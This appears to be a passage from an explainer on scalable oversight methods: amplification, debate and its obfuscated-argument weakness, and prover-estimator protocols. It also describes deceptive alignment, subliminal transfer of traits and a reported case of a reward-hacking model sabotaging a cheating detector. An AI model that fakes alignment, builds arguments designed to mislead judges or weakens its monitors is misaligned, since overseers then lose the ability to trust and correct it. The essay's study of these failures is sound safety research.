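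This explains why agreement can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently, but not why the model improves on problems it used to get wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the improvement comes from training on other problems. Each training step combines updates from many problems, 256 in their main runs, and any single problem contributes less than 1 per cent of the change in its own answer. They calculated that a training step would still make the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of 76 problems whose most common answer was wrong.

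Wrong rewards cancel out in this way only if they don't all push in the same direction. If a fraction *ε* of the rewards is reversed at random, the average training step is (1 − 2*ε*) times what it would be with correct rewards. With 30 per cent reversed, the step is 40 per cent as long but points the same way. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of rewards by a single rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the average step no longer pointed the right way. Even when the rewards came from ordinary voting, the model trained on correct answers finished ahead.

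Two further experiments suggest how to delay or prevent a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards answers that agree with the answers to a rephrased version of the question. Accuracy stayed stable with this method where it fell sharply with plain voting. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small model on 64 multiple-choice questions, and when the model collapsed, it chose the same letter for most of them. The researchers added a bonus for varied answers. In one version of the training, preventing a collapse took a smaller bonus than reversing one.

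Neither remedy supplies the missing information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that agreement offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". In the transit comparison, the overseer could also check consistency by asking about the designs in the opposite order. That would expose a model that favours whichever design comes first, but not one that always gives construction cost too much weight.

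IDA can give a better training signal than agreement, because an overseer can look for reasons an answer is wrong. How much better depends on what the overseer can find out beyond what the copies report.

### How quickly errors can grow

A small calculation shows why errors matter so much in a loop. Suppose each answer in a new round depends on three subanswers from the previous model, and one wrong subanswer is enough to spoil it. Let *e*(*n*) be the chance that the model is wrong after *n* rounds, and let *d* be the error that distillation adds each time. The chance that at least one of three subanswers is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

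*e*(*n* + 1) ≤ 3*e*(*n*) + *d*

If the model starts out wrong once in a thousand answers and distillation adds the same amount of error each round, then *e*(0) = *d* = 0.001. The bound rises to 0.004 after one round and 0.121 after four. After six rounds it is above 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

Now suppose the overseer asks three copies for each subanswer and takes the majority. If the copies' mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, which is about three in a million when *e* is 0.001. The bound becomes

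*e*(*n* + 1) ≤ 3(3*e*(*n*)² − 2*e*(*n*)³) + *d*

and stays near 0.001 however many rounds follow. The cost is nine calls per question in place of three. Christiano calls this kind of step *reliability amplification*, because it makes the system more dependable without making it able to do anything new.

If all three copies always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is wrong as often as a single copy. In an intermediate case, the three copies share half of their mistakes and make the other half independently.

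| Rounds | No vote, or all mistakes shared | Vote of three, half of mistakes shared | Vote of three, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

With three subanswers per question, the vote keeps shared errors from growing from round to round only if copies share less than about a third of their mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two companies' models. That isn't quite the same quantity, but it suggests that copies of one model could easily share more than a third of their mistakes.

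Voting also has to start early. Even if mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three can't control an error rate above about 12 per cent, because the three subanswers then add errors faster than the votes remove them. In the example without voting, the bound passes that rate in the fourth round.

The calculation is pessimistic in some ways, because a wrong subanswer doesn't always make the final answer wrong, and in the 2018 experiment look-ups of true facts kept correcting the model. But *d* probably won't stay constant, because the model has to learn harder things in later rounds.

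Voting therefore depends on making the copies' mistakes differ. Lee and colleagues trained separate models, and Zhang and Parkes had one model work out each sum in different ways. The usual method is to sample several lines of reasoning from one model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives an example in which a vote over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM on school mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Taking more than 40 samples adds little, presumably because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to many of the remaining questions.

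### How much one call can hold

Voting can keep errors down, but each round also requires one call to do the work of several. If every question needs three subanswers and distillation is perfect, one call does the work of three bottom-level calls after one round and of 59,049 after ten. The network stays the same size and does a limited amount of computation per answer.

Some questions probably have no shortcut. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and a long list of conditions, and someone asks whether any setting satisfies them all. The question is easy to split by turning the first switch on and asking about the other 99, then turning it off and asking again. A tree of copies would always find the right answer, but it would have 2¹⁰⁰ branches at the bottom, more than a million trillion trillion. If a network of reasonable size could learn to answer every such question in one call, it would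 be a fast general method for a class of problems that most computer scientists believe has none.

The difficulty is milder in multiplication. Lee and colleagues report that models trained to multiply without written steps did badly on longer numbers, so self-training was not feasible. Models that kept writing the steps reached nine-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues think the steps might be removed gradually, but they did not try this.

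IDA may not need complete compression, though. Many large trees are repetitive. A 29-digit addition repeats the same small operation 29 times, and a network can learn such a pattern without storing each case. The distilled model also only has to improve on its predecessor enough for the next group of copies to improve too, even if it doesn't match the amplified system. After training, an overseer could still consult several copies about an important question, just as AlphaZero still searched when it played.

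However, a partly compressed model might lose an ability it needs. In the transit comparison, it might learn to estimate costs and passenger numbers but stop noticing the rare station that has no lift, which would hardly change its average score.

### A company that calls its method IDA

Deep Cogito has applied a loop of this kind to large language models. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes amplification as using more computation to reach a better answer, with techniques like step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to reach that answer with less reasoning or none.

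The company made its first claims in April 2025, when it released five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It said each outperformed the best open models of its size on most standard benchmarks, and that a small team had developed them in about 75 days. It also said the method works on all kinds of tasks, including those without automatic checks. This claim is the most relevant to IDA, because the other self-training results without an external reward come mostly from problems with a single right answer.

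Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed in July with four models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The company said the largest model matched the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 with 60 per cent shorter reasoning, which it attributed to a better "intuition" for which line of thought to follow. It said all eight model sizes cost under $3.5 million in total. That figure includes data and experiments but not the original training of the models the company built on, which for the first release were Llama and Qwen.

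Deep Cogito reported all of these results itself. If they hold up, the models reason more briefly with equal accuracy, as they should after successful distillation. But the company also trained the largest model directly on its thinking process, to discourage it from "meandering", so some of the reduction in length may come from leaving out unnecessary words. The company doesn't say in either announcement how many rounds it ran or how much each one added. An independent test would have to compare the model after each round with a copy of the same base model given an equal amount of ordinary training.

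Such a test would also have to check that the model had learned something new. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes a form of self-distillation applied to Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning first. The researchers started with reasoning turned off, but after training the model began to reason anyway. They concluded that most of the apparent improvement came from recovering an ability it already had.

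Even a large, well-confirmed gain would not test the argument that IDA is safe. That argument depends on the overseer's judgement, whereas in Deep Cogito's loop the new model learns from whatever the old one concluded after reasoning for longer. If longer reasoning made the model better at telling users what they want to hear, distillation would pass on that skill as readily as it would pass on better mathematics. The company calls IDA an alignment strategy and presents it as a way past the limits of the overseer's intelligence, but the results it published with these models measure capability and don't show whether the models' aims stayed the same from one round to the next.

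## Can every hard question be split into pieces that people can judge?

Even if training lost nothing from round to round, it could teach a model only what an overseer and many copies of the model can work out together. Some questions may be impossible to answer this way, however many copies take part. People who debate this often conflate a strong claim with a weak one.

The *strong claim* is that HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves, can answer any question a capable model can answer. The *weak claim* is that, for whatever model exists now, some way of splitting questions makes the combined answers at least slightly better than the model's own. Christiano and colleagues relied on the weak claim when they argued that ten copies need to do only slightly better than one.

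The weak claim is enough for one useful round of training but not for many, because the gains could shrink. If the first round raised a score by 10 points and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points, even though splitting helped every time.

IDA can be competitive only if something close to the strong claim is true. If reinforcement learning can produce a model that solves problems no tree of people could work through, IDA will fall behind. Safety can require even more, because an overseer who scores a model's proposals also needs the information the model has about them.

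### What a tree of limited workers can solve

Researchers use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, to study what the tree could do in principle. They replace the person with a computer program whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such a program can solve alone form the class P.

Suppose two players take turns setting the 100 switches from the earlier puzzle, and the first player wins if the final setting satisfies every condition. To find out whether the first player can force a win, each copy again asks two others, one about the game with the next switch on and the other about the game with it off. On the first player's turn, the copy answers yes if either reply is yes. On the second player's turn, it answers yes only if both are. No copy does more than a moment's work, and the top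 copy's answer is correct.

This game is typical of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* showed that amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate can all solve problems in PSPACE. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, showed that amplification can go further and solve every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Roughly, one copy reports the state of a computer after a given number of steps by asking another copy about the step before. Each question stays short because even a huge step number takes little room to write down, so the tree can be enormously deep.

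Debate instead solves the switch game by having two debaters who can foresee every outcome play it once. The judge checks only the final setting. If the first player can force a win, the debater on that side will do so. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that the judge can verify a property of the whole tree by looking at one path down it.

The judge may not need to read the whole path. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can decide a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

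### What the analogy leaves out

These results assume models that play perfectly. A model that always knew who would win the switch game could solve problems that probably no practical machine can solve. An argument that IDA or debate is safe when training is perfect therefore applies only to systems that probably nobody can build. The results are still useful for roughly comparing methods, but they don't predict what a trained model will do.

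They also assume that the person never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal studies of debate treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct. In their own model, people can carry out a check wrongly. Each extra check then makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps, a sound argument of 30 steps will survive only about 55 per cent of the time. Ought had this problem when it showed each judge one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable.

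Many small checks can still be better than one large check if each is much easier. Someone reviewing a conference timetable can compare two entries reliably, but is more likely to make mistakes when searching the whole timetable for clashes. Zhang and colleagues work out how much easier each small check has to be to make up for the greater number. The trade-off depends on the reviewer's expertise and tiredness, which the complexity classes don't account for.

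The analogy also assumes that the tree already has a method. People following written instructions can carry out any computation in small steps, so a tree can run any program. Ought acknowledged in 2018 that the difficulty is getting the tree to *find* the right program through short pieces of work. The rule for splitting is obvious in the switch game, but nobody has a comparable rule for finding a new idea in physics.

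### Problems that people have to live with

A person who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually spent weeks on the earlier chapters, learning concepts and developing a sense of which approaches tend to work. A worker with 15 minutes can't acquire any of that, so Ought itself chose this as a particularly hard case for factored cognition. Its researchers suggested having the tree of workers write out the concepts as a large structure of linked definitions and propositions, but said it wasn't clear how to do so.

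They recognised that this resembled an older, largely unsuccessful approach to AI, in which programmers tried to write down knowledge as explicit rules. They thought their approach had one advantage. The tree can use impractically slow methods, such as considering every pair of phrases in a sentence to work out its meaning, because nobody intends to run the whole tree and the model only has to learn the results. This helps if the model can find a shortcut to the answer, but researchers still have to produce enough correct examples for it to learn from.

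Another reply is to use the tree to choose the method as well. The first subquestion can be "what approach should we take?", and many copies can work on it before any start on the problem itself, so a person who first thinks of a poor way to split a question doesn't have to use it. But each of those copies also sees only a small part of the problem, so the proposal works only if short pieces of thought can produce good strategies.

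Researchers can also relax the limits. In a version called strong HCH, copies can pass each other references to long documents, so a question about a novel doesn't have to include its full text. A copy also persists after answering, so the person can ask it further questions and it can build up understanding over time. One critic noted that this persistence weakens the case for having a person in charge, because a copy that is already more capable than the person could make progress by consulting itself, and it isn't clear what the person adds. The changes that make the strong claim more plausible therefore also make the process less like a series of small steps that a person can inspect.

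### Knowledge that nobody can reach by asking

A model may know something without having an argument for it. Barnes described a heuristic that worked on all the training data and seems reasonable in general. If the model appeals to it in a debate, the judge can confirm it only by going through the training data, and can't do that each time such a question arises. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano observed in *Debate update* (2020) that a human expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of an answer without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

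Christiano tried to define the property an overseer would need to cope with such knowledge, and called it *universality*. Roughly, an overseer is universal if someone who has heard its view would gain nothing by also learning what the model believes. The overseer only has to know what the supervised model knows. If HCH is universal, the tree can study the model's computation, find out why the model favours an answer, and judge whether the reason is good.

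The amount of work this takes matters as much as whether it is possible. Christiano assumed that if a tree with a budget of *N* could imitate a computation, a tree with a budget of *kN* could learn all the knowledge the computation contains, where *k* is fairly small. A critic tested this assumption on an imaginary theorem-proving program that reasons like Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for finding results by intuition. A tree could imitate the program one operation at a time without understanding it. To see *why* the program's guesses are usually right, the tree would have to untangle the computation, and the work might grow far faster than *N*. Christiano's definition describes what success would be, but it doesn't establish that HCH succeeds.

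By 2020, Barnes and Christiano were looking for another way to handle knowledge that comes from patterns in data. They mention "learning the prior", in which a model searches for background assumptions that people find plausible and that help them predict the data. People can then apply those assumptions to new questions. This would give the overseer something like the expert's experience, at least where somebody can write it down.

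### Training on whole answers

If the next model is trained only on the question and the final answer, there seems to be little reason to split the question. A group of experts could discuss the whole problem together and would probably reach an answer sooner. The scheme is also somewhat circular. People write out their reasoning in small steps because they don't trust a model trained on whole answers, but the small steps are too slow, so they then train a model on whole answers.

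The objection is right about questions that people can already answer, where splitting has little purpose except practice. Harder questions have no expert group to consult, and splitting is meant to produce an answer that nobody could otherwise give. The critic who raised the objection accepted this use of splitting.

Decomposition can make the training answers trustworthy without making the trained model transparent, as with *X* in the 2018 experiment. Inspecting the model's own reasoning requires another tool. The training answers are trustworthy only if somebody can tell a good decomposition from a bad one, which turned out to be harder than the early proposals assumed.

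### A false step that neither side can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. The debater divides all the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Nine of these statements are true and one is false.

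The honest opponent knows that one must be false but doesn't know which. Suppose the opponent guesses, and the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten again. After three rounds, the opponent has one chance in 1,000 of having picked the false claim every time, and about 300 more rounds remain before the ranges are small enough to check. The debate will almost always end on a true statement, so the dishonest debater will win.

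Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. They don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. Their concern came from debates about physics, where people who knew the subject argued before judges who didn't. For every physics question they studied, they could build a false argument whose flaw was hard to find.

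In their recipe, the dishonest debater picks a related statement that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is false. The debater argues that this statement is true and supports the answer, then defends it in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Since the debater doesn't know which statements are false, questioning the debater won't reveal them.

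The judge can't reject every long and delicate argument, because honest arguments can be long and delicate too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics and already had about 30 statements, and one mistake could make the whole argument fail. To side with the honest debater on a single statement, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

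IDA has the same weakness. An overseer might split a question into subquestions that look sensible but that no copy can answer reliably. The resulting tree would look much like a good one unless somebody checked all of it. In the transit comparison, an overseer might accept that a design is safe because 1,000 parts each seem safe, when the copies can't recognise the one that isn't because it falls outside what they know, however reliable they are on familiar questions.

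Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that a vast argument was sound by exploring a small part of it, but they concluded that this was "overly optimistic". If the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust a conclusion only when the debaters could write out the whole argument for it and a judge could check that argument. In complexity terms, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE or beyond to a much smaller class called MA. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a serious restriction because a model's own working may be quite short while the version that a person can judge is too long for the model to produce.

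With this, the person who had proposed IDA retreated considerably from the strong claim. Under the weaker claim, people could still trust arguments that were short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few.

### Paying for estimates instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, built a new form of debate around robust arguments. In the older form, the second debater had to point to a false statement. In theirs, the *estimator*, Bob, only has to say how likely each statement is to be true. One round goes as follows:

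1. The *prover*, Alice, splits her claim into several smaller claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim, and Alice splits it in turn. At the last level, a person judges the claim.

Alice earns more the further Bob's probability was from the truth, but only if she named the right direction. Under this rule she can't profit from a flaw that she can't find herself, as the trick with the factors shows. Bob doesn't know which of the ten ranges contains a factor, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being empty. Alice doesn't know either, so she will most likely pick an empty range, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range again in the same way, his error falls to about 1 point.

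Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, without using too much more computation than she does. Alice then gains little from a false argument, even if nobody finds the mistake.

The price is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by expressing a little doubt about every part. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that is *stable*. Let *ε* be the most that anyone changes the probability of any single smaller claim. An argument is *ρ*-stable if such changes alter the conclusion with probability at most

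*ρ* × *ε*

Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 10 of the 40 must be faulty to overturn the claim. If somebody picks those 10 at random, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being faulty, and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of 1,000 steps to be true, one faulty step is enough to overturn it. Each step then has only a one in 1,000 chance of being the faulty one, so *ρ* is 1,000.

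The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim in the argument she uses, which rules out the knowledge without reasons that Barnes described. Each split must produce only a few smaller claims, because the proof's limit on Bob's work contains the factor 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of those claims. Ten claims contribute a factor of about a billion.

When Alice's claim has no stable argument, the method tends to reject it even if it is true. This is a safe way to fail, but the method's usefulness depends on how many important truths have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. A participant in the physics debates objected that anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the original problem was how to recognise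 the honest ones. The participant acknowledged that the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

The proof also needed repair because an early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error.

### How much robustness a checker can use

A later protocol covers the same stable problems with stronger guarantees. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice answers the smaller claims herself. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or he can choose one of the claims at random for the next round. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her when most do not, a random choice among the papers she counted as support has at least a one in four chance of landing on a false claim. She loses at once if she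 says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, because a single error would overturn that majority.

Bob doesn't need to know which claim is false. If the argument has *d* levels, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions give him a 95 per cent chance of catching a false answer. A five-level tree that split every claim into 99 papers would have about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. The result also holds for each question separately, while the 2025 guarantee against false answers holds only on average.

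Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses only people's judgements, without information about how they reach them.

For IDA, these results suggest that the overseer should ask for overlapping evidence. Three separate estimates of construction costs are better than one that depends on a long chain of figures. But some of the questions that matter most for safety are unstable by nature. A computer network is secure only if every route into it is closed, and a plan is harmless only if none of its steps does harm. Extra evidence can make each part of such a claim more certain, but one false part still makes the whole claim false.

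### Experts who can rule answers out

People can sometimes judge answers to a question without splitting it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that a specialist who can't solve a problem may still be able to rule out one answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient, for example, may be sure that the cause isn't heart disease. Each expert can look at the whole problem but judges only one possible answer.

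Their method needs a list of *K* possible answers and an expert for each. For every question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether that expert's answer is the right one. A yes identifies the correct answer. A no only rules one out, but it is still informative, because a good model should rarely choose an answer that an expert has excluded. If *q* is the share of these exclusions that the model avoids, an estimate of its accuracy is

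*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four possible answers, a model that avoids the excluded one 90 per cent of the time is right about 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 per cent of the time. Exclusions are weaker evidence than correct answers, so the researchers need about 386 of them to estimate this model's accuracy as precisely as they could with 100 correct answers. With ten possible answers and the same 70 per cent accuracy, they need about 1,243.

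Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical and financial questions. They also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agent designs, and they report that the agents improved. In an IDA experiment, such estimates could show whether each round had made the model more accurate, even on questions that no single expert could answer.

The method needs a complete list of possible answers and experts who are right about their own fields. It therefore often suits a diagnosis but not an open-ended research plan. It also measures a model's accuracy across many questions without showing which answers are wrong. If there are only two transit designs to choose between, ruling one out answers the whole question, so the expert's task is no easier.

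## Do the overseer's intentions survive many rounds of training?

Even if people could split every important question, IDA would be safe only if the models went on trying to help their overseers. Christiano's argument that they would do so works like a proof by induction. Let *X*₀ be the first model, and let *X*ₙ₊₁ be the model that researchers distil from Amplify(*H*, *X*ₙ). The argument has three parts:

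1. *X*₀ tries to help its overseer.
2. If *X*ₙ tries to help, so does Amplify(*H*, *X*ₙ).
3. If Amplify(*H*, *X*ₙ) tries to help, so does *X*ₙ₊₁.

If all of these are true, every model in the series tries to help, including the last and most capable, so nobody has to make a powerful system with unknown aims helpful in a single step. In Christiano's illustration, people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they build one with an IQ of 200, so the overseer is never far behind the model in training.

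A small chance of failure in each round can become a large one over many rounds. If every round had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the models' helpfulness, and failures were never repaired, the chance that it survived would be about 82 per cent after 20 rounds and 37 per cent after 100. Repairs may be possible, because a more capable overseer might be better at finding the situations in which a model misbehaves. But a model that has stopped trying to help can't be trusted to inspect its successor.

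### What the models have to preserve

Suppose an AI system is painting a wall, and the owner wants it blue. The system is helpful in the sense the induction requires if it tries to paint the wall the colour the owner wants, even if it picks slightly the wrong blue or leaves the paint uneven. It is not helpful in that sense if it paints the wall perfectly but also plants a bomb. Christiano has said that IDA is meant to prevent intentional catastrophes, and that avoiding honest mistakes is a separate problem.

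Paul Christiano hopes the models will be *corrigible*, meaning that they are honest, help people notice and correct mistakes, and leave people in control. An early model doesn't need to know much about human values to be corrigible. If it learns to be helpful and its successors stay helpful, a later, more capable model can find out what its users value.

One critic argued in 2018 that a model trained on examples would learn only how a corrigible overseer behaves, not the concept behind the behaviour. Each new model would then differ slightly from the one before. Having copies vote would keep a model close to its predecessor, but the predecessor would already have drifted, and many small random changes can add up to a large one. The outcome depends on whether small departures tend to correct themselves, which nobody has measured over many rounds.

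### Is the first model helpful?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the best-known critique of the scheme in 2018. He was most interested in imitation. An exact imitation of a good person would have that person's intentions, whereas a system trained to win a person's approval might learn to manipulate them.

However, he thought imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming them. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators, but they need pencil and paper to imitate one. A model that could imitate a person exactly would have to be extremely capable, and nobody would yet have a way to align it. The safety of an inexact imitation depends on the kind of error it makes. A slightly less clever copy of a good person would probably be safe, but a copy that people merely can't tell apart from the original might have any fault that people can't detect.

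Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He expected early models to be weaker than people and to make mistakes "all over the place", and he wanted to ensure that being less clever didn't make them harmful.

He later argued that progress in language models had made Yudkowsky's position look much worse than it did in 2018. These models imitate people inexactly, do useful work, and their answers about what one ought to do broadly match people's, although they are not yet powerful enough to be very dangerous. A critic replied that good behaviour in a weak system gives little reason to expect a stronger one to behave well. Another pointed out that people often say lying is wrong and lie anyway, and that a model can imitate both.

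The first reply is less damaging to this part of the induction than it may seem, because *X*₀ is supposed to be weak. If today's models are helpful enough to start from, the remaining doubt is whether amplification and distillation keep later models helpful.

### A bureaucracy of well-meaning workers

Yudkowsky's main objection to amplification was that a group can lack a property that all its members have. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and people outside receive sensible replies in Chinese. Even if the room understands Chinese, the man doesn't, so he can't use the room's understanding to order the meal he would like. In the same way, the good intentions of people in a large organisation may have no effect on plans that none of them understands.

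Yudkowsky imagined workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then leave. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they managed it by following instructions they didn't understand, they would be running somebody else's program. Letting them refuse instructions wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the method was being used for good or harm.

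Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is searching for outcomes that people don't want. He proposed to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. He accepted that good parts don't always make a good whole, because well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided up, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

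This reply relies on the overseer meeting a condition that is hard to check, instead of on a general principle. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano conceded that a group of corrigible individuals need not be corrigible and described two ways this could happen. In one, ideas and habits spread through the group because they are good at spreading, and they could eventually behave like agents with aims of their own. He thought this was probably solvable, but said that researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

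The other can happen in two sensible-looking steps. The overseer asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values, then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. In the transit comparison, one copy would turn the city's priorities into a formula, and others would search for the plan with the highest score. Without any malice, the group is now maximising a proxy, which IDA was supposed to avoid. Christiano wrote that preventing this takes more than "being sensible". The overseer has to know which kinds of search are dangerous, and he expected that to require theoretical progress.

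The experiments with sub-agents don't settle this dispute. In the transcript where an AI tutor pushed a malicious link, the model asked harmless questions about gardening, and the combined answer was useless. This shows that harmless questions can produce a bad answer, but the failure was neglect, which is less serious than a harmful search.

### Attacks that work on every copy

A group also has to resist outsiders. Christiano imagines a worker who, on one day in a million, has an urge to destroy everything. If such days come at random, several copies checking one another will almost never all have the urge at once. But a clever argument might persuade the worker to sabotage the project whenever they hear it, and it would work on every copy that heard it. Christiano calls the problem of making a group harder to attack than its members *security amplification*.

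Suppose it takes a fairly complicated message to corrupt one person. In his approach, a group breaks every complicated message into pieces too simple to corrupt anyone, so an attacker has to find a message that is dangerous even in pieces. Researchers could then build groups out of groups, and the simplest successful attack should become more complicated each time.

To make this precise, Christiano imagined a process that generates questions at random. If the process produces a question *Q* with probability *μ*(*Q*), the question's complexity is

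*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*)

In base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits. The process can generate a question by picking a subquestion of an existing one, so a subquestion that could have come from many different questions is more likely to turn up, and therefore simpler. "When did this happen?" could belong to a question about the causes of the Great Depression or to one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of the original to be simpler than it. Someone who saw only the subquestion would then have at most a one in 32 chance of guessing the original. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity, but he hoped a better one would support the same argument.

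He also suggested a way to test whether simple questions are safe. One person reading a question every 30 seconds could read about 200,000 in a year, and ten people could read two million. He thought they could learn whether 100 million random questions included a successful attack by concentrating on the suspicious ones. He would feel fairly safe relying on a careful overseer for 10⁸ questions (a complexity of roughly 27 bits on his scale) and quite unsafe for 10³⁰ (roughly 100 bits).

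He proposed doing the splitting through *meta-execution*. An agent sees a short message containing pointers to other messages, and can open a pointer, start another agent, send it a question, or reply. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". No agent would have to read the whole phrase, because separate copies would each look at one word and answer questions about it. An agent higher up would see only something like "the claim that [x] has property [y]". An attacker would have to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves, which should be harder than sending it to them.

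This protection reduces capability. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates badly. Christiano expected that after enough splitting, the system might know no French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the system could still learn to use outside experts safely. But people who build AI systems without this restriction would have better translators.

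A more serious objection is that meta-execution can run any computation. Agents could keep a program's instructions behind one pointer and its current state behind another, and work through the program one harmless step at a time. An attacker might then send a message that causes the group to run a harmful program without any agent seeing anything alarming. Something similar happens in computer security, where attackers can sometimes build a malicious program entirely from fragments of legitimate code already on a machine.

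The system's defenders could accept that it can run anything and hope that harmful messages are hard to find. But limiting what each agent sees also makes attacks harder for any agent to notice, so the group may become less secure even as each agent becomes more secure. Christiano later wrote that the basic approach was still plausible but meta-execution could not work on its own. Researchers seem to have largely dropped the subject. A later search of LessWrong for either term found one passing mention in the previous three years.

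### How training can add an aim

Distillation could fail even if the amplified system were perfectly helpful. Training selects a model by its answers, and many models with different aims could give the same ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It's easy to test that the program solves them, but hard to test that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory chips to send a radio signal.

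A model could match the amplified system's answers because it is trying to help, or because it has some other aim and gives the expected answers so that its trainers won't change it. Researchers call the second case *deceptive alignment*. The training score can't distinguish the two models as long as both give the same answers in training. They would behave differently later, when the deceptive one found a chance to act on its real aim.

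Experiments in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) give this worry some support. Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The original model named owls as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time, and the newly trained copy did so over 60 per cent of the time. Misbehaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

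In IDA the new model will often have the same starting point as the copies that produced its training answers. In the 2018 experiment, for example, *X* learned from a slightly older version of itself. A person could therefore approve every training answer and still pass on a trait that appears in none of them. This may also help the induction, because a helpful disposition might spread as easily as a harmful one, but checking the answers isn't enough to find out which disposition the new model has received.

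Training by reward can also produce misbehaviour that nobody rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

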